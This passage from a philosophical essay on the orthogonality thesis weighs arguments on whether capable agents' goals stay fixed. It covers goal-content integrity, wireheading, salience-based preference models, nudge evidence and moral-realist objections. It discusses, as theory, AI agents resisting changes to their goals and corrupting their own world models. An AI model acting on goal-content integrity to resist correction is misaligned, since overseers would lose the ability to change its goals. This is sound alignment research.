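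Yudkowsky also grants that an agent needs some way to rank its options when deciding which experiments to run or which questions to use computing power on. Facts about the world don't supply a ranking. The expected number of paperclips can, but then the agent's goal affects what it learns. After a few years in the same library, a paperclip maker and a poet of equal ability would know very different things. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns skill at reaching ends, not what an agent knows. But the first view still has to explain why this knowledge doesn't affect the agent's final goals in turn.

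### Gandhi and the pill

Its explanation is goal-content integrity, the reason an agent has to prevent changes to its present final goals. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, and he judges that future by his present values, not those the pill would give him. A paperclip maximiser would refuse for a similar reason to rewrite itself as an agent that promotes the welfare of sentient beings. It compares its options by how many paperclips would be made, and the change would lead to fewer.

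This argument might seem to imply that environments can't change beliefs either. Someone who thinks the sky is green could refuse to become someone who thinks it is blue, because by their current belief that future self would be mistaken. Yudkowsky answers that an agent knows its sensors would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so it expects to be right more often if it bases its belief on the reading. It has no comparable reason to let a reading determine whether it wants paperclips, since it doesn't expect that policy to produce more of them. This is a good argument for the first view because it explains why the same agent would welcome the environment's influence on its beliefs but resist any influence on its final goals. The agent itself therefore has a reason to keep U fixed.

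Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to an end it has, and an agent that has abandoned an end no longer has it. This seems right about a goal that simply lapses. It is less convincing about the pill, because Gandhi would have to decide to swallow it while he still opposed murder, and he would be choosing the option that he expected to lead to more deaths. The argument is also about what counts as irrational, whereas the first view depends on a prediction about behaviour. A system that picks actions by how many paperclips they lead to will not pick one that stops it from caring about paperclips, except in the special cases where giving up that goal would lead to more paperclips.

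A more serious limitation is that goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to resist change but not the ability. Someone could give Gandhi the pill without his knowledge. An agent also won't protect its goals if it doesn't understand how they work or doesn't notice that its surroundings are altering them. So the argument applies best to agents that already understand themselves well, and it explains little about how they got their goals.

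### A fact about agents or a way of describing them

People often let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are, so new experience changes their beliefs about what they want. He admits that this does not cover every case. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, without caring much about children at the time. This person seems to be choosing a new final goal, though Bostrom says they may already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or of having the experiences of being a parent.

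That may be true of some parents. But if a defender of the first view can always find a deeper goal behind an apparent change of goals, no evidence could count against the view. The view is informative only if an agent's goals are more than a way of describing whatever the agent does.

A variation on the two-site example shows how hard it can be to tell an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Agent A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that site 2 is rich, and values every clip equally. Agent B puts the chance at 0.6, but values a clip only half as much if site 2 is rich, and 1.75 times as much if site 2 is empty. For A, the two possibilities have weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For B, they have weights of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, so both agents give every option the same score. Both choose site 1, and both would give up as many as 60 clips to learn whether site 2 is rich.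 Their behavior at these sites doesn't reveal that their beliefs and values differ.

B's values are odd, and most people would prefer to describe both agents as A, but the agents' behaviour alone can't justify this choice. The problem gets worse if the agents may also be bad at planning. An agent that makes many paperclips might be a good planner that wants them, or one that hates them and always picks the worst action for its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's behaviour can't be uniquely divided into a goal and a method of pursuing it. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because some wrong divisions are about as simple as the right one. They conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which can't come from observation alone.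 Later work still relies on this result, including *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which tries to learn how goals produce behaviour from examples where the goals are known.

Limited attention creates a similar ambiguity. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, a model in which getting information takes effort can produce the same choices as any model in a standard family where the agent's tastes vary at random. A shopper's choices could therefore reflect steady tastes and limited attention, or full attention and changing tastes. But the two kinds of model can predict different choices when the options change. Matějka and McKay point out that in a model of random tastes, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. In their example with three options, adding one does make the agent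 more likely to choose an existing option.

So the split is hard to observe, but it could still be real. Sometimes an observer has good independent grounds for assuming what an agent's goal is. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that combines this assumption with data on where players aim their serves to infer how they think each serve affects their chance of winning.

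Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a more general reason to think that capable agents have something like separate beliefs. They consider an agent that can take any of a large number of goals as an instruction, including goals with many steps, and that achieves each one nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that its behaviour across those goals determines an approximate model of its environment. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and watch which one it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which sub-goal is more likely to succeed. By varying the sub-goals, the observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

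√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. Longer goals and better performance reduce the error. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked well on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate.

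This is good evidence for the first view, at least for general agents. The same information about the world serves every goal, as one would expect if the environment determined one part of the agent and the goal were a separate input. However, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model of the world, not that the agent plans with one. It also assumes that the observer knows the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a model. Their method derives a model from behaviour and goals. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so none of them works for an observer who has only the behaviour.

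They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no such model. One can often still assign it beliefs and utilities that fit what it does, and perhaps even do the same for an agent that acts completely at random and has learned nothing. For simple systems like these, the split between beliefs and utilities is only a way of describing them. *Math for AI safety* observes that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only as long as the mechanisms around it stay the same. If someone rewired the heater so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need to track which mechanism does what, separately from its target temperature. The split therefore seems to become more real as agents become more general, and the thesis is mostly about general agents.

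One purely mathematical argument against separating beliefs from goals is weak. Any bounded utility U over observations can be rewritten as a probability distribution g, with U equal to log g plus a constant, so one could describe a goal as a kind of belief. But the agent would still have two distributions, one for what it expects and one for what it prefers, and ordinary evidence would change only the first.

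### Agents inside the world they model

The expected utility formula treats an agent as standing outside the world it reasons about. A real agent and its model of the world are both physical objects, so the agent can damage or alter its model. Some critics argue that such an agent cannot separate how it models the world from what it values, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore fails for any agent that acts on the physical world.

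The argument starts from an exception Armstrong allows to the orthogonality thesis, for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. A chess program can have any goal within the game, because nothing on the board affects how the program works. But an agent powerful enough to reshape the physical world is an important part of that world, so its model of the world has to include itself. Its goal will then refer to its own machinery, at least indirectly, so the exception covers every agent powerful enough to matter.

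Suppose an agent consists of a world model, a process that updates the model, and a search for good plans. Updating makes the model match the world, while the search looks for plans that make the world match the goal. Each process could succeed by interfering with the other. The easiest way for the search to get a high score might be to corrupt the model until it shows billions of paperclips, a failure known as wireheading. The updating process could also interfere with the search, because the model's predictions influence which plans are chosen, and those plans change the world. A sufficiently powerful updating process might therefore reduce its errors by steering the search toward plans that make otherwise false predictions come true. On this argument, preventing wireheading requires the agent's goal to include an instruction not to break the world model. If every powerful agent needs that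 instruction, then powerful agents can't have goals that lack it.

Defenders of the thesis reply that an accurate model is an instrumental goal, so nobody has to add it. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to understand whatever affects the supply of paperclips, and it will look after its model as it looks after its factories. (It must have a reasonably good model to begin with, or it could not work this out.)

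Whether wireheading violates an agent's goal depends on what the goal is. If the agent wants a high reading on a counter, tampering with the counter achieves its goal. If it wants actual paperclips, it will use its current model to evaluate the plan to corrupt that model. The current model predicts that the plan will produce very few paperclips, so the agent will reject it, just as Gandhi refuses the pill.

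In the opposite failure, the model manipulates the search. To do this, it would have to track the true situation, predict how the search would respond to various false pictures, and choose the most useful one. That would take a planner with its own goal, which would make the model a second agent inside the first. Training might conceivably produce this by accident, but nobody has to design an agent that way, which is enough for the possibility reading. In a large neural network, modelling and search may not be separate components, in which case it would make little sense to ask which could manipulate the other.

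These replies seem convincing for goals like making paperclips, which give an agent a reason to keep its beliefs accurate. They work less well for goals that an agent could satisfy by making its beliefs inaccurate. An agent whose final goal was to *believe* that there were many paperclips might corrupt its model at the first opportunity and soon stop being capable, much like the agent that wants to be stupid. Self-reference thus adds some goals to the list of exceptions, but not the ones that people worry about. It also makes the first view less secure in another way, because the separation between beliefs and goals in an agent inside the world it models depends on physical machinery continuing to work, and other agents may be able to interfere with that machinery.

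## Second view: questions and attention help to form preferences

The first view has trouble explaining why the sign on the delivery screen led a hurried customer to order the most popular dish instead of fish. On that view, his choice must come from a change in his beliefs or in the options he thinks of, but he had already thought of the fish. The sign did suggest that the popular dish was unlikely to be terrible, but this hardly explains the switch, because he would not accept popularity as a reason if he stopped to think. The sign mostly changed what he had in mind when he chose. On the second view, an agent's preferences depend partly on which questions it is asking and which features of its options it notices, so an environment can change what an agent prefers while giving it almost no new information.

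### Judgments that survive questioning

Koralus, who gave this example, set out the erotetic theory behind it in his 2023 book *Reason and Inquiry*. "Erotetic" means "having to do with questions", and the theory starts from the idea that people's judgments, including those about what to do, depend on the questions they have taken up. People can therefore choose differently among the same options depending on how the question is asked. For example, people choose differently, on average, when a form asks whether to reject an option than when it asks whether to accept it.

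A question can also improve a judgment. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at your watch justifies a belief about the time. Then somebody asks whether a person knows the time if they look at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Most people conclude that the person does not, and so they give up the definition, although they have learned no new fact about watches. Koralus argues that the new opinion is still their own, whoever raised the question, because they used their own judgment to change their minds.

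He holds that reason "weakly" seeks erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a judgment would stand whichever questions the agent took up from an appropriate range. The seeking is weak because looking for every possible question would lead to scepticism and paralysis, so reason only requires people to respond to the questions that do arise. Guests at a lovely dinner are not irrational if they never ask whether even lovelier friends are sitting at another table, but they would be if someone pointed that table out and they refused to see that it was better. A judgment can also be in equilibrium without anyone having tested it. For example, the person with the carefully stocked fridge will usually choose what long reflection would have recommended.

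The theory relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which Koralus does not fully define. He thinks nobody could, because an inquiry into which questions are appropriate would have to settle its own boundaries. In practice, communities work out which questions are appropriate over time. Scientists, for example, can publish without ruling out an evil demon that falsifies their observations. So other people influence an agent's judgments both by raising questions and by settling which questions the agent has to be able to answer.

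On this account, ordering the popular dish is a mistake because the fear of missing out is not a reason the customer would stand by if questioned. But this assumes that something about him already determines how he would answer. A formal model of preference provides one possible description of what that something is.

### Weights and salient properties

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) try to explain them. In their model, each option has various properties, but only some of these motivate the agent in any given context. They call these properties "motivationally salient" and call the set of them, M, the agent's motivational state. M varies with the context, but the agent's "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed. The agent prefers one option to another if the weighing relation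 ranks the first option's salient properties above the second's. The same weighing relation can therefore produce different preferences in different motivational states.

In the simplest version, each property P has a weight w(P), and the value of an option x is the total weight of its salient properties:

V(x, M) = Σ w(P), over all P in M that x has

Suppose the customer gives "healthy" a weight of 4, "popular" a weight of 2 and "quick" a weight of 1. The fish is healthy, and a burger is popular and quick.

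| Salient properties | Fish | Burger | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, popular, quick | 4 | 3 | Fish |
| Healthy, popular | 4 | 2 | Fish |
| Popular, quick | 0 | 3 | Burger |
| Popular | 0 | 2 | Burger |
| None | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

He prefers the fish as long as he notices that it is healthy, and the burger wins by 3 to 0 if he does not. His weights are the same in every row. To change his preference, the sign has to make him stop thinking about health, because the fish still wins by 4 to 3 when he notices everything, including popularity. Dietrich and List allow for this kind of crowding out. They cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States as suggesting that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good a donation does.

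The example also illustrates erotetic equilibrium. A customer who prefers the burger would stop preferring it if someone asked him, "Is it healthy?" But if he had chosen the fish with health in mind, he would not change his choice when asked which dish was more popular or which would arrive sooner.

Dietrich and List think the first view could explain some of these cases as learning, but not all. Learning normally rules possibilities out for good, which makes it hard to explain a person who keeps switching as the context changes. It also requires the agent to have already given some probability to every relevant outcome, including any it had never thought of. Their best example is a man fighting an alcohol addiction. He won't go into a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would become salient there and reverse his present preference for not drinking. He doesn't expect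 to learn anything about wine, so the value of information, as the first view calculates it, gives him no reason to stay outside, although he clearly has one.

Dietrich and List's model is flexible, but it can't fit every pattern of behaviour. They assume that the properties shared by any two possible motivational states also form a possible motivational state. They then prove that an agent's preferences fit a single, fixed weighing relation exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, when further properties become salient, the agent's preference between two options that have none of them doesn't change. A man who reversed his preference between two unhealthy dishes merely because health had become salient would violate the second condition, so no fixed weighing relation could describe his preferences.

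To apply the test, an observer needs some independent idea of which contexts make which properties salient. Otherwise the observer can explain away any awkward result by supposing that the man had also noticed something else. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the model needs such auxiliary hypotheses, but reply that other sciences need them too. Even a modest hypothesis, such as that at most three properties can be salient at once, implies that the agent can never sort its options into more than eight levels of preference.

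### How much attention changes people's choices

Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on nudges. It is indirect evidence for the second view, since some nudges may work without affecting attention. A default option, for instance, may work by sparing people the trouble of filling in a form.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. An effect of this size would move an average person to about the 67th percentile of the group that received no nudge, a substantial change for such a cheap intervention.

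But journals tend to publish successful experiments, which inflates averages of this kind. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) analysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of publication bias. They ran the analysis once on all the effects and once on only the most precise effect from each study.

| Type of nudge or choice | Uncorrected d | Corrected d, all results | Corrected d, most precise results |
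|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food choices | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The first corrected analysis is inconclusive about whether the overall average differs from zero, and the second favours a real average effect by about three to one. For nudges that work through information, however, both analyses favour an average of zero by more than ten to one. This is evidence against the second view, because a sign advertising the most popular dish seems to be a nudge of this kind. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also reanalysed the data, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and found a corrected average close to zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a larger synthesis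 of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the corrected average is again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The average effect may be the wrong measure, though. The second view implies that changes in attention change choices, but not necessarily in the direction the designer wanted. If a sign makes some customers order the popular dish and puts others off, the average effect could be zero even though the sign influenced everyone. Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects vary within every type of nudge, and within every area of behaviour except finance.

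Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) estimates the size of this variation. The effects that go in the intended direction average 0.26 under the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 under the model of Szaszi and colleagues. These figures show that nudges differ a good deal in their effects, but not that nudges usually work, because the positive half of any spread has a positive average. For example, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 would average about 0.24. Even the conclusion that effects differ a good deal depends on some guesswork. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so both models infer most of the negative effects by assuming that the true distribution is symmetrical. Replication Index points out that a lopsided distribution, with many tiny effects and a few large ones, could produce the same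 data.

Some of the variation has nothing to do with attention, either. The most extreme result in the data, an effect size (d) of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served larger portions. The figure is so high partly because everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which made the standard deviation used to calculate d very small. For total calories, d was about 0.80.

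A better way to avoid publication bias is to look at every trial an organisation has run. DellaVigna and Linos did this for 126 trials by two "nudge units", with 23 million participants. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point figure seems to be the most trustworthy of these estimates, and it suggests that nudges have a real but small average effect.

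*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an earlier finding that nudges that make healthy food easier to reach have a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics, which suggests that effort often matters more than attention. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If that is right, nudges mostly bring out wants people already have, as one would expect if people's weights were fairly stable.

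So the evidence supports a modest version of the second view, that changes in presentation sometimes alter people's choices, usually slightly. It does not show that such changes routinely transform what people want. How strongly context affects other kinds of mind, such as language models, is a separate empirical question, and the effect could be larger.

### Whether attention can be wrong

If preferences depend on attention, people can criticise a preference by criticising the attention behind it. Dietrich and List use this to make thick rationality precise. A critic might object to how an agent weighs the properties of an outcome, or accept the weights and object that the agent is ignoring properties it ought to consider. For example, a theory of rational self-interest counts only properties that affect the agent, whereas a utilitarian theory counts everyone's welfare.

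Some philosophers argue that patterns of attention can wrong other people. Suppose a woman with a history of alcoholism, sober for eight months, comes home from a party smelling of wine that another guest spilled on her. Her husband immediately thinks she has been drinking. He can't help having the thought, so it would be harsh to blame him for it. But what he does next is partly up to him. He can remember how proud she has been of her progress and consider other explanations, or he can brood all evening and notice only what confirms his suspicion. On this account, the brooding wrongs her, because spouses owe each other fair attention. Similarly, a supervisor who never gets round to reading a student's best essay wrongs her, even if his low opinion of her fits all his evidence, whereas a lecturer at another university who hasn't read the essay does not.

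Norms like these would threaten the orthogonality thesis if intelligence itself required an agent to follow them. A highly intelligent agent would then have to attend to other people's suffering, for example, and this might affect what it wanted. But these obligations come from relationships, and failing to meet them is a moral fault. The suspicious husband may still be a superb planner. Intelligence in the narrow sense only requires an agent to notice what matters to its own ends, so agents with different ends would have to attend to different things.

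The same account partly supports the first view, because it holds that people's goals largely determine what they attend to. Someone who wants coffee before writing a paper will notice the kettle and not the dusty floor. However, goals don't fully control attention. A car crash outside the window will distract almost anyone, and people who try not to think about a white bear soon find themselves thinking about one. Attention could hardly be an independent source of preferences if goals always controlled it, but the second view requires only that they sometimes fail to.

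### What the thesis would be about

If an agent's weights are stable, the orthogonality thesis is easily restated to say that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any weighing of properties, while the environment changes which properties are salient. Dietrich and List offer a translation of their model that would suit a defender of the first view, in which the agent has fixed preferences over the options *as it perceives them* and the context changes its perception. For example, someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white is indifferent between them, but may come to prefer one after learning to notice the difference. Dietrich and List think that the choice between the two descriptions may ultimately be a question for psychology.

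On either description, noticing more does not make agents more alike. Suppose a second customer gives "healthy" a weight of only 1, with "popular" at 2 and "quick" at 1 as before. When neither customer thinks about health, both prefer the burger by 3 to 0, so their disagreement about how much health matters does not show. When both think about all three properties, the first prefers the fish by 4 to 3 and the second still prefers the burger, by 3 to 1.

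Weights alone may be a poor guide to what an agent will do, however. Dietrich and List apply their model to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player adds up the payoffs that are salient to her. A player for whom only her own payoff is salient will defect, because this earns her one more whatever the other player does. A player for whom both payoffs are salient will cooperate, because this raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if he defects. These two players have identical weights in the model, though most people would say that the first is selfish, the second is generous, and their final goals are different.

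A ruthless player might study her opponent's losses closely and not care about them at all, so selfishness is not always a failure to notice other people. The model would have to class those losses as not salient for her. Schwarz makes a related objection in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. He reads the model as a flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that scores options by their properties, and says that Dietrich and List never explain what makes a property count in a given context. If a property counts when it is one of the agent's reasons, he argues, then its connection to attention is unclear. Dietrich and List do leave this open, saying that salience might involve attention, emotional response, a qualitative understanding of the property or simply awareness of it.

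This objection seems right. If salience includes caring, part of what people normally mean by a final goal belongs to the motivational state and not to the weights. A thesis about weights alone would leave out the difference between the selfish player and the generous one. The orthogonality thesis would therefore have to cover both an agent's weights and its dispositions to find certain properties salient in certain contexts.

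The weights themselves may also change. Dietrich and List mention that an agent has to take on a weighing relation "in the first place", but their model does not cover how this happens or why the relation should last. If people partly discover their values by making decisions, as Koralus suggests, then a customer who keeps ordering burgers may come to give health a lower weight. At first this would look the same as inattention, but a reminder about health would bring an inattentive customer back to the fish, and would not do so once the weight of health had fallen below 3. There may be no deeper, fixed weights that explain such changes. In that case "final goal" would not name anything fixed in the agent, and the thesis would have to be that, for nearly any level of intelligence and nearly any pattern of choices across contexts, some possible agent has both.

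That version needs more exceptions. An agent whose preferences reversed every time it looked at a different screen would never finish a long project. Anyone who controlled the screen could also charge the agent a fee to exchange its fish for a burger, and another to exchange the burger for fish. To remain capable, such an agent would need to protect its plans, like the man who stays out of the bar. His reason resembles goal-content integrity, except that he is guarding against a change in what is salient. Very capable agents might therefore choose more consistently than people do. But this doesn't favour any particular goal, since an agent that always makes paperclips is as consistent as one that always helps the poor.

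The theory of erotetic equilibrium does not favour particular goals either. Koralus compares the AI adviser he would like to see to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student faces the central questions in an area but does not try to persuade the student of the tutor's own answers. Some of those answers rest on intuitions that are hard to analyse further, such as whether a given action was right, so the tutor and the student may reach opposite conclusions and both be in equilibrium. If this can happen to two people who have worked through the same questions together, it should be at least as likely for agents with very different intuitions. Anyone who expects intelligent agents to reach the same goals therefore needs a further premise, for instance that there are moral facts which sufficiently good reasoning would reveal.

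## Third view: well-informed reasoning leads to particular goals

On the third view, agents that reason well enough and know enough will come to have much the same final goals. This view rejects the orthogonality thesis. It rests on three premises: that some goals are more worth pursuing than others, regardless of what anyone wants; that a sufficiently intelligent and well-informed agent would discover which goals these are; and that the discovery would move the agent to pursue them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, and remarks that if it were true, the universe would be a remarkably benign place, where anything intelligent enough would inevitably work against what is objectively bad.

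If all three premises are true, no highly intelligent agent can keep wanting only paperclips. A large part of Bostrom's graph would then be empty, and even the possibility reading would be false, except perhaps for agents that had just become intelligent and had not yet worked out what to want. A defender of the thesis has to reject only one premise to block the argument.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

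The best-known argument that an end can be irrational in itself is Parfit's case of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He knows in advance that the pain will be as bad as on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Since he has no false beliefs, any mistake he is making must lie in what he wants.

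*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, it argues, a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The author is about 85% confident that there are objective moral truths, and puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50%.

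The comparison has a weakness. Parfit's man already knows all the relevant facts, so becoming more intelligent would not help him discover more of them. If his preference is irrational anyway, that suggests an agent could know all the facts and still want the wrong things. The case therefore supports the claim that some ends are better than others, but it makes it harder to believe that intelligence would lead an agent to them.

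The example may not even support the claim about ends. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses a more detailed version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen says she seems to change her final goals twice a week. She therefore violates goal-content integrity, which Bostrom himself expects an intelligent agent to protect. If this is right, Hortense is a poor planner, and we can explain what is wrong with her without objective values. A paperclip maximiser does not have this problem, because its final goal stays the same.

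None of this shows that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is false. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that about 65% of the metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards it. But a defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept moral realism and still deny that every intelligent agent would discover the moral truths or care about them.

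### Whether an intelligent agent would find out

The best reason to expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths is that, by definition, it is better than people at nearly everything. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point to argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two notions of intelligence. The case combines the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control with the orthogonality thesis. The first claim is about general intelligence, which humans also have to a lesser degree, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at achieving given goals, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. They accept both claims on these interpretations, but say that the claims don't together support the conclusion, because "intelligence" means something different in each.

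Müller and Cannon doubt that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout would help. If it means general intelligence, it includes ethical reflection. People sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, and a superintelligence should be able to do this better. If it means only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the system would become dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could widen its view like the general would not also ask whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

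Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Believers in AI risk readily imagine it thinking that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off, but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether keeping promises is better, or whether the moon is made of green cheese. Its intelligence would make it less likely to believe the claim about the moon, because that claim is false. Whether it would accept the claim about promises depends on what "better" means. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments",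 it may well be true that not killing everyone is better, but the superintelligence could agree and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon need a meaning that doesn't depend on the superintelligence's goal but would still give it a reason to act differently.

A system can widen its view greatly while keeping the same final goal, which seems to answer the charge that the argument uses two notions of intelligence. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, and the Go program that models its electricity supply still has the goal of winning at Go. Both have reconsidered their means. So a machine with only instrumental intelligence could be dangerous if that intelligence was broad enough. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

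The reply leaves open whether there are moral truths for a machine to find. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* compares moral truths with mathematical ones. Nobody can see or touch a number, yet a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, so its reasoning could presumably reach moral truths as well. The essay adds that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant machine that rejects evolution, even though we would expect a good general reasoner to accept it.

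However, mathematical errors tend to be discovered. A machine with false beliefs about calculus would eventually contradict itself, and the bridges it designed would fail. It is less clear what would go wrong for a machine with false moral beliefs. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible and plans for it consistently. If reasoning mainly removes contradictions, agents with different starting points may settle on different but equally consistent values, just as two people can both reach erotetic equilibrium and still disagree. A moral realist can accept this, since a truth can exist even if not everyone can discover it. To save the argument, defenders of the third view have to claim that reasoning also lets agents recognise new moral truths directly. Some philosophers believe people can do this, but it would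 be hard to show that any sufficiently intelligent machine must have the same ability.

Moral learning may also be psychologically connected to other learning. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other relevant features of a situation together. If machines are similar, a system would probably acquire moral abilities as it became generally intelligent. Railton does not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence, so his hypothesis bears on which agents are likely but does not challenge the orthogonality thesis read as a claim about which agents are possible.

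### How an agent could reason about its own ends

Petersen argues that a superintelligence would probably be ethical, starting from the premise that nobody can write down a complex goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be too small to hold any paper, and whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left who could use it to clip paper. If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, a superintelligence with this goal becomes much less threatening. The machine would have to work out such details for itself, and so learn part of its final goal.

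It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. Learning requires a standard that separates right answers from wrong ones. If that standard is a further goal, then the further goal was the agent's final goal all along. If there is no standard, the agent has swapped one goal for another without learning anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists it among three philosophical problems for getting machines to learn human values.

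Häggström relied on similar reasoning in an exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that the goal of such a machine was always to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have an ordinary, stable final goal, which the third view denies.

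Petersen responds to the dilemma by using coherence as the standard. Coherence is the fit among all of an agent's beliefs and aims, and he thinks it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. For example, a machine whose instructions both require and forbid very short paperclips has to resolve the conflict, and a machine that learns that a certain material does not exist can no longer aim to make paperclips from it. Petersen also cites Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money. "Happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new end, even if one says that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only discovered a better means.

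This is a serious difficulty for the first view, which relies on a clear division between a fixed goal and changing beliefs. If an agent's final goal is vague, what it learns will help determine what the goal becomes, so its epistemic environment will influence its final goals. But this does not imply that different agents will arrive at the same goals, or at good ones. Petersen argues that any superintelligence will also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, are enough to make it behave ethically.

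*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* suggests one belief that might lead an agent to particular goals. Parfit argued that the difference between oneself and other people matters less than it seems, so an agent that cares about its own welfare might have to care about everyone's. This could work for an agent that began as an egoist, but a paperclip maximiser values its own welfare only as a means to more paperclips, so it has no concern for itself to extend to others. Petersen's argument also applies only to goals that are too complex to specify in advance. Someone who wanted a machine to calculate the decimals of pi could state that goal exactly, leaving the machine little to interpret.

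### Whether the discovery would move it

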